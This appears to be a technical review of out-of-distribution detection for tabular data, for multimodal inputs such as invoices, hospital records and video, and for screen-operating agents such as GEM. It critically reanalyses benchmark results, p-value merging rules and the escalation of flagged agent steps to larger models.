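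| Detector | Random split | New entities | Worst table, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 67.6% | 56.6% | 13.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, columns | 78.6% | 74.2% | 48.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, columns, tuned | 75.2% | 74.4% | 47.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, embedding | 83.8% | 67.5% | 18.7% |
| Mahalanobis, columns | 73.8% | 71.2% | 46.5% |
| Mahalanobis, embedding | 85.6% | 73.6% | 50.6% |
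| CCD | 86.5% | 81.8% | 48.8% |

On random splits, the embedding works better than the columns for both nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance. With new entities, the columns are better for nearest neighbours, and the embedding is only slightly better for Mahalanobis distance. Learned embeddings therefore still offer no dependable advantage for tables when new entities are expected.

CCD had the highest average AUROC, 7.4 points above a tuned nearest-neighbour score. Wu and colleagues had chosen the number of neighbours that made this score least sensitive to new entities. CCD outperformed the tuned score on 12 of the 14 tables. After correction for multiple comparisons, its advantage was statistically significant against 14 of the 16 other detectors. The exceptions were Mahalanobis distance in the embedding and an outlier score computed with TabPFN, which averaged 74.9%. With two other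 foundation models, TabICLv2 and TabDPT, CCD led the tuned score by 6.8 and 6.6 points.

The detector is still far from reliable. Its FPR95 was 50.3%, and on its worst table it did slightly worse than guessing. Its performance also depends heavily on which class is treated as unknown. When Wu and colleagues left out the second-smallest class instead of the smallest, CCD's average AUROC was only 68.9%, compared with 64.1% for the tuned nearest-neighbour score.

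Removing the confidence lowered the AUROC by 3.3 points, removing the distance in the class-separating directions lowered it by 2.4, and removing the embedding distance lowered it by 1.4. Removing the distance on all columns did not reduce it. Weighting the three distances equally lowered the AUROC by only 0.7 points, so an operator could skip the weighting in step 5 at first. Wu and colleagues did not try a version calibrated on familiar rows in step 4, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the simulated newcomers and how much from combining several scores.

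The method also assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning the known and new sellers are random draws from the same population. If the marketplace opens in another country, the new sellers may differ from the old ones far more than the old ones differ from each other, and CCD will raise too many alarms. A steady trend over time causes the same problem. As with a conformal threshold, the number of groups matters more than the number of rows.

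### Medical tables

How well a detector works on hospital records depends heavily on what counts as unfamiliar. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used two sets of intensive-care records, eICU with about 55,000 patients and MIMIC-IV with about 18,000. They trained networks to predict which patients would die in hospital and applied 17 detectors to each network. They also tested seven methods that model the data directly. The table gives the AUROC of two detectors on a ResNet adapted to tabular data.

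| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Mahalanobis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 96.9% | 63.6% |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 99.7% | 19.5% |
| MIMIC-IV, first in the cardiovascular unit | First in other units | 74.0% | 65.0% |
| eICU, Caucasian | Other ethnic groups | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger | 55.4% | 53.9% |
| eICU, over 70 | Younger | 51.6% | 47.1% |

Mahalanobis distance separated the two collections almost perfectly but barely separated older patients from younger ones. Whether that is a failure depends on the detector's purpose. In Wu and colleagues' terms, a younger patient is a new entity with a known class, since the possible outcomes are still death and survival. A detector that accepts such patients does harm only if the model's predictions for them are worse.

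Azizmalayeri and colleagues also multiplied a single column by 10, 100 or 1,000, much as confusing grams with milligrams would. On eICU, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose with the factor, from 74.4% to 88.9% to 91.3%. The AUROC of confidence fell from 49.4% to 35.1% to 16.8%, because the network became more certain as the value became less plausible. At a factor of 10, a method that compares how densely rows are packed around the new row and around its neighbours reached 84.4%, better than either. For errors of this kind, an operator should also check each column against its plausible range, which takes almost no computation and shows the reviewer which value is wrong.

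### Alarms and lost accuracy

A shift in tabular data often does little harm to predictions. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine foundation models on tables about credit, voting and lead in children's blood. Moving to a different population lowered their AUROC by 0.3 to 6 percentage points. Predictions are harder for new entities. In *Beyond IID*, only two properties, grouped splits and more than 100,000 training rows, significantly worsened the ranking of foundation models against other methods. So a new seller's listing can be more likely to get the wrong label even when it belongs to a known category.

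In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors' alarms coincide with lost accuracy. They used TabPFN and TabICL on 14 datasets, half of them ordinary tables and half made from embeddings of images or texts. In seven datasets, the shift reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 points, which they counted as harmful. They ran each detector on batches of 128 rows, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms on unshifted data.

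Nearest-neighbour distance flagged at least 95% of batches in six of the seven harmful cases. But it also flagged more than three quarters of batches in six of the seven harmless ones, so its alarms were a poor guide to accuracy. Mahalanobis distance raised as many needless alarms and missed many harmful batches. Relative Mahalanobis distance flagged fewer than half of the batches in five harmless cases, but only 40% to 67% in five harmful ones.

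Nguyen and colleagues argue that distance cannot fully solve this, because it changes when rows move anywhere, while accuracy falls only if more rows land where the model makes mistakes. Their own method, CALD, briefly trains the last part of the model to contradict its predictions on the new batch while still labelling a set of familiar rows correctly. This is easier when the batch is unlike the familiar rows. With the better of the two foundation models for each dataset, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches in six harmful cases, but also over 90% in two harmless ones. For these results, they chose its learning rate using known unfamiliar data.

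Distance tracked accuracy better for whole tables. *TabMF* (Kamel, Atienza et al., 2026) trained two encoders that turn an entire labelled table into one embedding. Across nine prediction tasks, it compared the distance between the familiar and shifted tables with the average loss of accuracy measured in earlier work. The rank correlations were 0.92 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a set of ordinary summary statistics. Nine tasks is a small sample, and the encoders need labels for the shifted rows, which an operator could use to measure accuracy directly.

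## Combining text, image and table scores in one agent

An agent that pays invoices may receive an email, a scan of the invoice and a table row with the supplier's payment history. The agent has to make one decision about whether to go ahead, but each modality (kind of input) has its own encoder and its own distance scale. An operator can build a single detector in three ways.

- **Joining:** the detector puts the three embeddings end to end in one long list and measures one distance.
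- **Merging:** the detector measures a distance for each modality and combines the scores.
- **Shared model:** one model reads all the inputs together and produces one embedding, in which the detector measures the distance.

### Why joining hides the table

Suppose the image embedding has 1,024 features, the text embedding 768 and the table embedding 20. If all the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared distance from the centroid in an embedding with d features averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d).

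Familiar table rows therefore have an average squared distance of 20, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. A row with a squared distance of 60 is 6.3 standard deviations above the average, and only about one familiar row in 140,000 scores as high. The joined embedding has 1,812 features, so its squared distance averages 1,812, with a standard deviation of about 60.2. If the email and the scan have average scores, the strange row raises the joined score by 40, or only 0.66 standard deviations. About a quarter of familiar inputs score at least that high. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about 1,912, so the row's squared distance would have to reach about 120 to set off an alarm.

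Dividing each modality's squared distance by its number of features before adding them reverses the problem. The table then dominates, and an image 6.3 standard deviations above its average raises the total by only about 0.9 standard deviations. Real features are correlated, so the figures will differ, but joining embeddings still gives each modality a weight that has little to do with its importance.

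Standardising the scores from each modality gives them equal weight, but their distributions can still differ in shape. In this example, about 0.7% of familiar table rows have scores more than 3 standard deviations above their average, compared with 0.2% of familiar images. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Combine and Conquer* when they combined 14 detectors on one model. They converted each score into a p-value, which depends only on the score's rank among familiar scores. *UnifiedAD* (2026) does much the same for colour images and 3D geometry, comparing each with its own normal examples before combining them.

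### Merging p-values

Two common rules for merging p-values can give very different answers. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of p-values. Fisher's method multiplies all of them together. If t is the product of three p-values, the formula in *CODiT* (2022) gives the combined value

p = t × [1 − ln t + (ln t)²/2]

The table compares these rules with two others. The Cauchy method converts each p-value into a value from a distribution with very long tails and averages the results, so a single tiny p-value has a large effect. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) describes the second rule, which multiplies the geometric mean of the p-values by e.

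| Rule | 0.20, 0.15 and 0.004 | 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06 | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.006 | 0.010 | None |
| Bonferroni | 0.012 | 0.18 | Any |
| Cauchy | 0.012 | 0.06 | Many kinds |
| Geometric mean × e | 0.13 | 0.16 | Any |

At an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, Fisher's method and the Bonferroni correction both flag the input with one very unusual part. Only Fisher's method flags the input with three slightly unusual parts, because it combines them as independent evidence.

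The modalities of one input are rarely independent. A new supplier's invoice may have an unfamiliar layout, come with an unusually worded email and have an empty payment history, all simply because the supplier is new. In the extreme case, the three p-values are always equal. Three values of 0.06 then provide no more evidence than one, so the combined value should be 0.06, but Fisher's method gives 0.010. In this case, a detector using Fisher's method with a 5% target would raise false alarms on about 12% of familiar inputs.

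The Bonferroni correction avoids these extra false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. According to *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023), methods such as the Cauchy combination test are much more sensitive than Bonferroni when p-values are strongly dependent, though their guarantee does not cover every kind of dependence. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) offers a procedure that limits false alarms under any dependence.

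An operator with enough familiar examples can keep Fisher's sensitivity by calibrating the merged score:

1. The operator uses one calibration set to convert each modality's distances into p-values.
2. The operator applies Fisher's formula to every complete input in a second calibration set.
3. The operator sets the threshold from these merged values, so that it flags the chosen share of familiar inputs.

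The modalities depend on each other in the second set as they do in later familiar inputs, so the false-alarm rate stays at its target. Each modality still has its own p-value after merging, so a reviewer can see whether the email, the scan or the table row caused the alarm.

Some modalities are more reliable than others. In tests on factory parts, *Cross-Modal Mapping and Dual-Branch Reconstruction for 2D-3D Multimodal Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that averaging image and 3D scores equally made defects harder to locate, and that weighting them by reliability worked better. A blurred scan of an invoice can similarly add noise to its merged score.

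### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* that an event can look normal in every modality and still be abnormal because the modalities conflict. Suppose a hospital treats both children and adults, and a six-year-old's record arrives with an adult's scan. The record resembles other children's records and the scan resembles other adults' scans, so their p-values might be 0.5 and 0.6. Fisher's method combines these into 0.66. No rule that merges only these two scores can detect the mismatch, because a correctly matched record and scan could have the same scores.

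Joining keeps information that merging loses. Suppose one feature of the record and one feature of the scan both increase with age, each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. A child's record and scan might both have a value of −1, and an adult's might both have +1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1 for either correct pair and 40 for a child's record paired with an adult's scan.

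However, the mismatch is as hard to detect among 1,812 features as the strange table row was, because it raises the joined score by only about 0.65 standard deviations. In *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) measure distance only in the directions in which familiar joined embeddings hardly vary. In the hospital example, the difference between the two age features is such a direction, with a variance of 0.05. If the detector used 100 such directions, the mismatch would raise the score by about 2.8 standard deviations.

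When there are few examples, the operator has to shrink the covariance matrix, which weakens this signal. Shrinking it 20% of the way towards equal variances would reduce the mismatched pair's squared distance from 40 to about 8.

Another solution is to predict one modality from the other and use the prediction error as a score. A model could estimate the patient's age from the scan and compare it with the age in the record. The study of factory parts uses a more general version, which maps image features to 3D features and back. CLIP's similarity between an image and its caption can serve the same purpose. Each check catches only certain conflicts. For example, comparing ages would miss a swap between two adults of the same age.

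The operator can test for such failures by swapping scans between patients. Random swaps will often produce plausible pairs, so it is better to choose patients who differ in a way the detector should detect, and to report the results separately for each kind of difference.

### One model for all inputs

A shared model can learn how its inputs relate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Attention Head Masking for Multimodal Document Classification* (Constantinou, Ioannides and colleagues, 2024) used Mahalanobis distance on documents whose words and page images pass through the same transformer. *Multimodal Classification and Out-of-distribution Detection for Multimodal Intent Understanding* (2024) used the same distance on a speaker's words combined with non-verbal signals.

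But a model that accepts several modalities may still keep their embeddings apart. *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations* (2025) found that the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings remained after ordinary fine-tuning, and that closing it for familiar inputs was essential to making full use of text. A model may also rely mostly on one modality. If the table is enough to predict the labels in the training data, the shared embedding may contain too little information about the image for any distance measured in it to reveal an unfamiliar one.

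An operator can check for this by changing one modality at a time. *iStructTab* (2026), a model for skin images and patient data, included a small test of this kind. Slight noise in the image left the raw class scores almost unchanged, while noise in the table changed them by about 0.134. The table noise was ten times as large, so the two results are not directly comparable. A fairer check would use changes that matter equally to a doctor and measure how far the embedding moves.

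### When a modality is missing

Replacing a missing input with its mean embedding can hide very unfamiliar data in the other inputs of a joined embedding. If an invoice has no scan and the operator fills in the mean image embedding, the image adds 0 to the squared distance instead of about 1,024. If the email is at an average distance, the table row then needs a squared distance of 1,144 to reach the threshold of 1,912, compared with 120 when a typical scan is present.

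A merging detector can leave out the missing score, but it still needs a suitable threshold. Invoices without scans may come from different suppliers than complete ones, so their emails and table rows may have different distances too. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, sets a separate threshold for each combination of available modalities. Three modalities have seven possible combinations: all three, three pairs and three single modalities. Each combination needs about 100 calibration examples for a stable threshold, so all seven need about 700. If some combinations are too rare, the operator can group similar ones, though this weakens the guarantee.

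Moayedikia developed this method for classifiers that return a set of possible labels, and in tests the sets contained the correct label as often as intended for every combination of modalities. The same way of grouping calibration examples works for distance scores. But the tests removed modalities artificially, so they don't show what happens when inputs that lack a modality also differ in other ways. For example, deleting scans from complete invoices quickly produces more calibration examples, but the resulting threshold will be misleading if real invoices without scans come mostly from small suppliers. If nearly every familiar invoice has a scan, it may also be worth raising a separate alarm when one is missing.

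### MultiOOD and tests on video

Most of the evidence on combining modalities comes from video. *MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of more than 85,000 clips from five collections, showing people performing actions such as pouring or drawing a sword. The modalities are video, audio and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. Optical flow is computed from the video, so the two are more closely related than an email and a table row.

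To test near-OOD detection, Dong and colleagues split the actions in a dataset into familiar and unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on a network that joins video and optical flow embeddings.

| Collection | Confidence | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 95.7% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| HMDB51 | 87.7% | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Kinetics-600 | 76.2% | 74.6% | 35.8% |
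| EPIC-Kitchens | 67.6% | 63.6% | 43.0% |

On the last two collections, Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing. Dong and colleagues did not test why. Too many irrelevant features would push the AUROC towards 50% but not below it, so something else must make unfamiliar clips look closer than familiar ones. One possible cause is uneven embedding lengths, which Müller and Hein found in image classifiers.

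Adding a modality can also make a distance detector worse. When audio was added as a third modality on Kinetics-600, the AUROC of nearest neighbours fell from 74.6% to 66.0%, while the AUROC of a score based on the classifier's outputs rose from 75.5% to 76.6%. The audio therefore seems to have helped the classifier but made distances in the joined embedding less informative.

Dong and colleagues also compared the class probabilities predicted from each modality alone. On HMDB51, the average difference between the video and optical flow predictions was 0.63 for familiar clips and 1.42 for unfamiliar ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their training method, Agree-to-Disagree, increases this difference. It trains both predictions to give the correct class the highest probability but to spread the remaining probability differently over the wrong ones.

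### Dynamic Prototype Updating

Li, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *DPU*, argue that Agree-to-Disagree treats all training examples too much alike. Forcing the modalities apart on a typical example can confuse the classifier. Their method, Dynamic Prototype Updating, works in three steps:

1. Training pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.
2. Each class has a prototype in each modality, which moves towards the average of new training examples. It moves less when those examples vary a lot, so that outliers have less influence.
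3. Training increases the disagreement between modalities more for examples far from their class prototype than for those near it.

The prototypes guide only training, and existing detectors then score the inputs. On Kinetics-600, DPU raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 35.8% to 54.2%, which is still close to guessing. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour detector rose only from 74.6% to 75.3%.

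The gains on far OOD looked much larger. With HMDB51 as the familiar data and Kinetics-600 as the unfamiliar data, DPU reduced the FPR95 of ViM, which combines features with class scores, from 13.7% to 0.01%. But when Doorenbos and colleagues trained DPU three times with the official code, the FPR95 on the same test averaged 8.5%. Their results on some other collections were better than the published ones, and the averages over collections were similar, so the 0.01% figure probably reflects variation between training runs.

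### A detector that uses the modalities separately

Agree-to-Disagree and DPU change the training but still apply ordinary detectors to the trained model. Doorenbos and colleagues instead designed a detector that uses the separate modalities when it scores a new input. It combines three kinds of information.

- **The relation between predictions.** For familiar clips, a weighted sum of the class scores from each modality closely matches the class scores of the whole network. The detector measures how far a new clip departs from this pattern.
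- **Distance in low-variance directions.** This is the Mahalanobis distance described for the hospital example.
- **The network's class scores.** High scores for a known class make the input look more familiar.

With Kinetics-600 as the familiar data, the detector had an average FPR95 of 39.7% on far OOD, compared with 45.9% for the next best method, which used the same trained network. The improvement on near OOD was small, from 44.4% to 43.1%. The detector also did slightly better than the alternatives in one non-video test, which used colour and depth images of objects.

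The table shows the FPR95 for different parts of the detector. The familiar data are from Kinetics-600, and the far OOD clips are from the HAC dataset.

| Information used | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between predictions | 64.1% | 57.1% |
| Low-variance distance | 71.6% | 52.7% |
| Class scores | 64.8% | 46.8% |
| Low-variance distance and class scores | 64.8% | 41.7% |
| All three | 64.0% | 41.6% |

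Once the detector had the distance and the class scores, adding the relation between predictions improved the results by only 0.8 and 0.1 percentage points. An operator could therefore try the simpler version first, which doesn't need a separate classifier for each modality. Doorenbos and colleagues also found that disagreement between the modalities was a weak signal on its own. Using the relation between predictions instead lowered FPR95 by 9.9 points in a near OOD test and by 16.0 points in a far one.

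With kitchen videos as the familiar data and Kinetics-600 as far OOD, adding audio to video and optical flow reduced this detector's FPR95 from 12.8% to 10.8%, even though audio alone gave 48.5%. So a modality that performs poorly on its own can still improve a combined detector, but the fall in nearest-neighbour performance shows that this depends on how the detector combines the modalities.

### Text, images and tables together

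No one seems to have published a test of a distance detector on text, images and tables together. None of the benchmarks that Mou and colleagues list includes tables as a modality. The closest test is probably in *iStructTab*, which combined images with table rows. It used only 60 examples and measured the classifier's confidence instead of distance. Its unfamiliar images were blank or random noise, which are much easier to recognise than, say, a scan from the wrong patient.

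Bhakta, in *How agentic AI and people improve out-of-distribution detection*, an article from the data company Centific, writes that distance to centroids or prototypes adapts well to agents that handle text, images and tables. The article gives no test or source for this claim, which rests on an analogy with results for each modality separately and for combinations such as video and audio. The analogy is weakest for tables, where distance often rises for a new seller or patient even when the correct label is a known one. The same newcomer may also send unusual text and images, so all three scores can rise together even when the agent has made no error.

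An operator who needs such a detector now can most safely start by merging the scores with a calibrated threshold, which prevents a long embedding from hiding a short one. Conflicts between modalities need separate checks. The operator should test the detector on inputs where only the text, only the image or only the table row is unfamiliar, and on mismatched and incomplete inputs, and report the result for each case separately.

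## Agents that operate screens

A screen agent operates a phone, computer or browser much as a person does. At each step it receives a screenshot and the user's instruction, and it returns one action, such as clicking a point or typing a word. The action changes the screen, and the cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. A detector can check each pair of screenshot and instruction before the agent acts. If the pair looks unfamiliar, the agent stops and alerts the user.

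The detector needs the instruction as well as the screenshot, because a user may open a familiar settings page and ask for a function that the phone doesn't have. An agent that proceeds anyway can do damage, for example by resetting the phone. *GEM*, which presents the best-known distance detector for agents that operate screens, distinguishes two sources of unfamiliar inputs. The agent may assume that a limited environment, such as a car's display, has functions it lacks, or the environment may change, for example when the user installs a new app.

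### How GEM works

GEM (Gaussian Embedding Modeling) needs access to the agent's internal features and to its training data, which serves as the reference set.

1. The operator runs every training pair through the agent and takes one embedding per pair from an encoder layer, which represents the input before the agent works out an action.
2. The operator computes a single centroid for all the embeddings, whatever the app or task.
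3. The operator measures the Euclidean distance from each embedding to the centroid.
4. The operator fits a Gaussian mixture to these distances.
5. Each component of the mixture gets a band, which runs from three standard deviations below its mean to three above.
6. For a new pair, the detector computes the distance to the centroid and accepts the pair if the distance falls inside any band.

Unlike mixtures over full embeddings, this mixture describes only one number per input, so each component needs just a mean, a standard deviation and a weight. The number of components m is the one that gives the lowest value of

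BIC(m) = −2 log L + m log k

Here L is the likelihood of the distances under the mixture and k is the number of training pairs. The first term rewards a close fit and the second penalises extra components. The usual form of this criterion counts all 3m − 1 free parameters, so GEM's version penalises extra components only about a third as much. The difference matters little if the results are stable, and in the paper's tests they barely changed once the search allowed enough components.

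Suppose the mixture has one component centred at 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another centred at 20 with a standard deviation of 2. The bands run from 7 to 13 and from 14 to 26. GEM flags an input at distance 13.5 because it falls in the gap between the bands. It also flags an input at distance 5, even though that input is closer to the centroid than any input it accepts.

An operator can get an ordinary distance score by counting how many standard deviations an input lies from the closest component. In the example, the input at 13.5 is 3.5 deviations from the first component and 3.25 from the second, so it scores 3.25. The input at 5 scores 5. The operator can then use a calibration set to choose the threshold instead of fixing it at three. If the distances follow a normal distribution, a three-deviation band falsely flags about 0.3% of familiar steps, which can still add up over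 a long task.

GEM's bands only partly fix the single centroid's problems, because they use an input's distance from the centroid and ignore its direction. In the earlier example, printed and handwritten invoices cluster around (−5, 0) and (5, 0), so every familiar input lies about 5 from the centroid. GEM would therefore flag an unfamiliar input at (0, 0), which a plain centroid detector accepts. But it would accept one at (0, 5), which is also 5 from the centroid. A mixture over the full embeddings would flag both.

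### Results on eight datasets

The test of GEM used Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, fine-tuned on AITZ, a collection of tasks in more than 70 Android app scenarios. New inputs from AITZ counted as familiar, and inputs from eight other datasets counted as unfamiliar. Four of those datasets came from smartphones, two from computers and two from web browsers.

The best of the five older detectors tested first was the plain distance from the centroid, measured in whichever layer of the model worked best. Its FPR95 was 48.92% on smartphones, 45.60% on computers and 31.75% on web pages. Two detectors based on the agent's confidence in its output had an FPR95 of at least 85% on every platform. The agent's outputs look much alike whatever the app, which probably explains these high rates.

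GEM classified between 89.53% and 100% of test inputs correctly, depending on the dataset, and reached 100% on five of the eight. Its accuracy averaged 23.70 percentage points above that of the best older detector for each dataset. It added 0.05 seconds (6.5%) to a step that took 0.77 seconds.

Accuracy overstates how well GEM detected unfamiliar inputs on the computer datasets, because familiar inputs far outnumbered unfamiliar ones. On ScreenSpot-Desktop, its accuracy was 96.86%, or about 31 errors per 1,000 test inputs. These errors must all be unfamiliar inputs that GEM accepted, because it made no errors on the same familiar inputs, from AITZ, in the tests where it scored 100%. The reported precision means that 3.26% of accepted inputs were unfamiliar, so GEM accepted about 963 of every 1,000 inputs, of which 932 were familiar. The test therefore had only 68 unfamiliar inputs per 1,000,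 and GEM accepted 31 of them, or about 46%. The same calculation gives 44% for Omniact-Desktop, the other computer dataset, and 1% for AndroidControl, a smartphone dataset.

The comparison of accuracies also depends on the thresholds. The developers set the older detectors' thresholds to maximise the share of unfamiliar inputs caught minus the share of familiar inputs flagged, regardless of how rare unfamiliar inputs were. On ScreenSpot-Desktop, the best-layer detector caught 97% of unfamiliar inputs but also flagged about 60% of familiar ones, so its accuracy was 43.46%. GEM caught about 54% of unfamiliar inputs and flagged no familiar ones. Much of the 53-point difference in accuracy therefore comes from the choice of thresholds.

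GEM is clearly better on smartphones and web pages, where it missed almost nothing and raised almost no false alarms. On computers it missed about 44% of unfamiliar inputs, close to the older detector's FPR95, although the FPR95 allows 5% false alarms. It is unclear which part of GEM helps, because the older detectors used other layers and a single cut-off, and *GEM* includes no test of a single cut-off on the encoder embedding.

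### Which layer separates the datasets

The older distance detector's performance depended heavily on the choice of layer. On smartphones, the AUROC was 50.94% in the last layer and 76.14% in the best one. Across the 28 layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, the AUROC generally rose with depth, then fell, and rose again in the last two layers. The ninth layer was best for four of the eight datasets.

One proposed explanation is that deeper layers keep more information relevant to the task and less general information about the picture and text, with a good balance around the ninth layer. The conference version of *GEM* adds that the last two layers may contain a kind of confidence estimate. Neither explanation has been tested, and the ninth layer may not be the right choice for another model.

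### Results with other models

GEM works much worse with some models than with others. With OS-Atlas, another screen agent, its accuracy was only 33.08% on smartphones, compared with 74.29% on computers and 83.02% on web pages. A detector that accepted every input would have scored almost the same, because familiar inputs made up about 29% of the smartphone test, 72% of the computer test and 83% of the web test. The higher scores therefore don't show better detection.

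The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that GEM accepted with each model, calculated from the reported accuracy and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall).

| Model | Smartphone | Computer | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1% | 44% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | under 1% | 36% | 0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 3% | 60% | 10% |
| OS-Atlas, both versions | 94% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | nearly 100% | 99% | 99% |

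The developers attribute the OS-Atlas result to the model's training data, which already included most of the smartphone datasets. An encoder trained on all these screens may place them close together, even if the operator's reference set contains only AITZ. This may not be the whole explanation, because UI-TARS-7B was also trained on varied screen data and GEM worked well with it on smartphones. For LLaVA-1.5, a general model, the developers suggest that the encoder captures too little visual detail for crowded screens.

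*GEM* also concludes from these results that new apps are harder to detect than new platforms, but the shares in the table don't support this. OS-Atlas failed about equally on all three platforms, and the Qwen models had the most trouble with computers.

### New source or new task

GEM separates AITZ from other datasets almost perfectly, but this does not show that it recognises tasks the agent can't do. Each dataset has its own devices, screen sizes and style of instruction, and OS-Kairos, one of the smartphone datasets, includes Chinese apps. GEM could be using any of these differences to tell the datasets apart. It flagged about 99% of inputs from AndroidControl, even though that dataset consists of everyday tasks in 833 Android apps and an agent trained on AITZ could presumably do some of them.

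GEM accepted many computer screens even though they look very different from phone screens, so screen format can't be the only thing that affects its decisions. A better test would leave whole apps out of the AITZ training data and use them as the unfamiliar inputs, so that familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same screen format and instruction style. The reverse test would show familiar apps on a phone with a different screen size. The detector should not flag these inputs if the agent still works.

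Distance from the centroid was also a poor guide to errors among familiar inputs. Within AITZ, the agent tended to choose the right action more often when the input lay farther from the centroid, though accuracy dipped slightly at middle distances. The developers suggest that the agent learns distant inputs better because they are less easily confused with others. An operator who treated a large distance as a sign of a likely mistake would often stop the agent on the inputs it handles best.

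### Passing flagged steps to a stronger model

The agent can pass a flagged step to a stronger model instead of stopping. GEM tests this by mixing AITZ inputs with inputs from OS-Kairos and sending the flagged ones to GPT-4o. The share of steps with the right action rose from 49.38% to 58.78%. Clicks improved from 45.14% to 55.40% and typing from 44.59% to 52.59%, while scrolling stayed at 63.11%. For the action that ends a task, the paper lists a gain of 28.06 points, but its figures (65.35% and 73.20%) give a gain of 7.85.

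The test doesn't show how much of this gain came from the detector. If the small agent is right on 50% of steps and the large model on 70%, sending a random half of the steps to the large model raises success to 60%. *GEM* reports neither a test that sends random steps to GPT-4o nor GPT-4o's success rate when used alone. GEM separated the two datasets perfectly, so it presumably sent every OS-Kairos step to GPT-4o and no AITZ steps. Where the datasets use different apps, a list of supported apps could separate them about as well.

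A later experiment with text-based agents includes the missing comparison. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested a small agent on 100 tasks involving calendars, emails and files, and sent 30% of its actions to a larger model. A trained gate chose which actions to send, using signals such as the agent's token probabilities, whether its tool calls were valid and how often repeated attempts agreed.

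| Actions sent to the larger model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| 30%, chosen at random | 60% |
| 30%, chosen by the gate | 69% |
| All | 82% |

Random choice produced 12 of the 21 points the gate gained. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining 9 points is −0.6 to 18.8, which includes zero, so they could be due to chance.

The evidence is somewhat better for a phone agent, although it doesn't use distance either. The agent in *GUI-JEPA* (2026) scores several possible actions and passes the step to a larger agent if the best action scores only slightly higher than the second. Alone, it chose the right action on about 60% of steps, compared with 70.87% for the larger agent. When it kept half of the steps and passed on the rest, the combined success rate was 69.67%. Passing on a random half would have given about 65.5%, so using the scores to choose which steps to pass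 on added roughly 4 points.

All of these figures except Younesi's are for single steps, but users care about whole tasks. If steps were independent, raising step success from 49.38% to 58.78% would raise the completion rate for five-step tasks only from about 3% to 7%. Checking one step at a time can also miss some failures. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, found that failed runs took 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones for one small agent and 2.5 times for another, partly because the agents repeated useless actions. A screen that reappears with the same instruction has the same distance every time, so if GEM accepted it once, it would accept every repetition.

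Wei and colleagues therefore trained one monitor to detect when the agent is stuck, using its last few actions and its written reasoning for them. A second monitor detects when the agent has finished an important part of the task, and a stronger model then compares the screen with the user's request. This check can catch an agent that has opened the wrong page and continues sensibly from there. Their system cost up to 74.6% less than using the large model at every step, with comparable success. An operator could run such monitors alongside a distance detector because they detect different problems.

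### Whether distance finds wrong clicks

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct later test of whether distance can identify a wrong click. Four open models were given a screenshot and an instruction, and chose one point to click, on tasks from four datasets. The paper compares 27 scores, including two distances computed on the average of the token vectors in the last layer. Each detector's calibration set came from the same dataset as its test data, so the comparison measures how well the scores detect errors, not inputs from a new source.

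The plain Mahalanobis distance was, on average, no better than chance at detecting wrong clicks. Its AUROC averaged about 48% and ranged from 38.6% to 58.1% over the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 12 of the 16, wrong clicks tended to score lower than right ones, which fits the finding that GEM's agent often did better far from the centroid. The relative Mahalanobis distance averaged about 80%, with a range of 68.1% to 86.3%, and beat the plain distance by 18 to 47 points in every combination. Kumar and colleagues think the subtraction removes differences in overall scale that are unrelated to the click.

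This is good evidence that distance can warn of errors if the operator uses the relative version. However, small classifiers trained on the same features to recognise wrong clicks usually did slightly better, and the relative distance had the highest AUROC of all 27 scores in only one combination. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor GEM's developers tested the other's detector, so nobody knows how well GEM's bands would detect wrong clicks.

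GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closed models, so Kumar and colleagues could test only scores based on the models' answers. Asking a model how confident it was gave an AUROC of 96.6% for Gemini on one dataset but 47.8% for Claude on another. Checking whether repeated attempts clicked near the same point worked best in six of 12 combinations. Results from open models did not help predict which score would suit a closed one. The operator therefore has to compare scores on the agent in use, and these can include a distance computed with a separate encoder.

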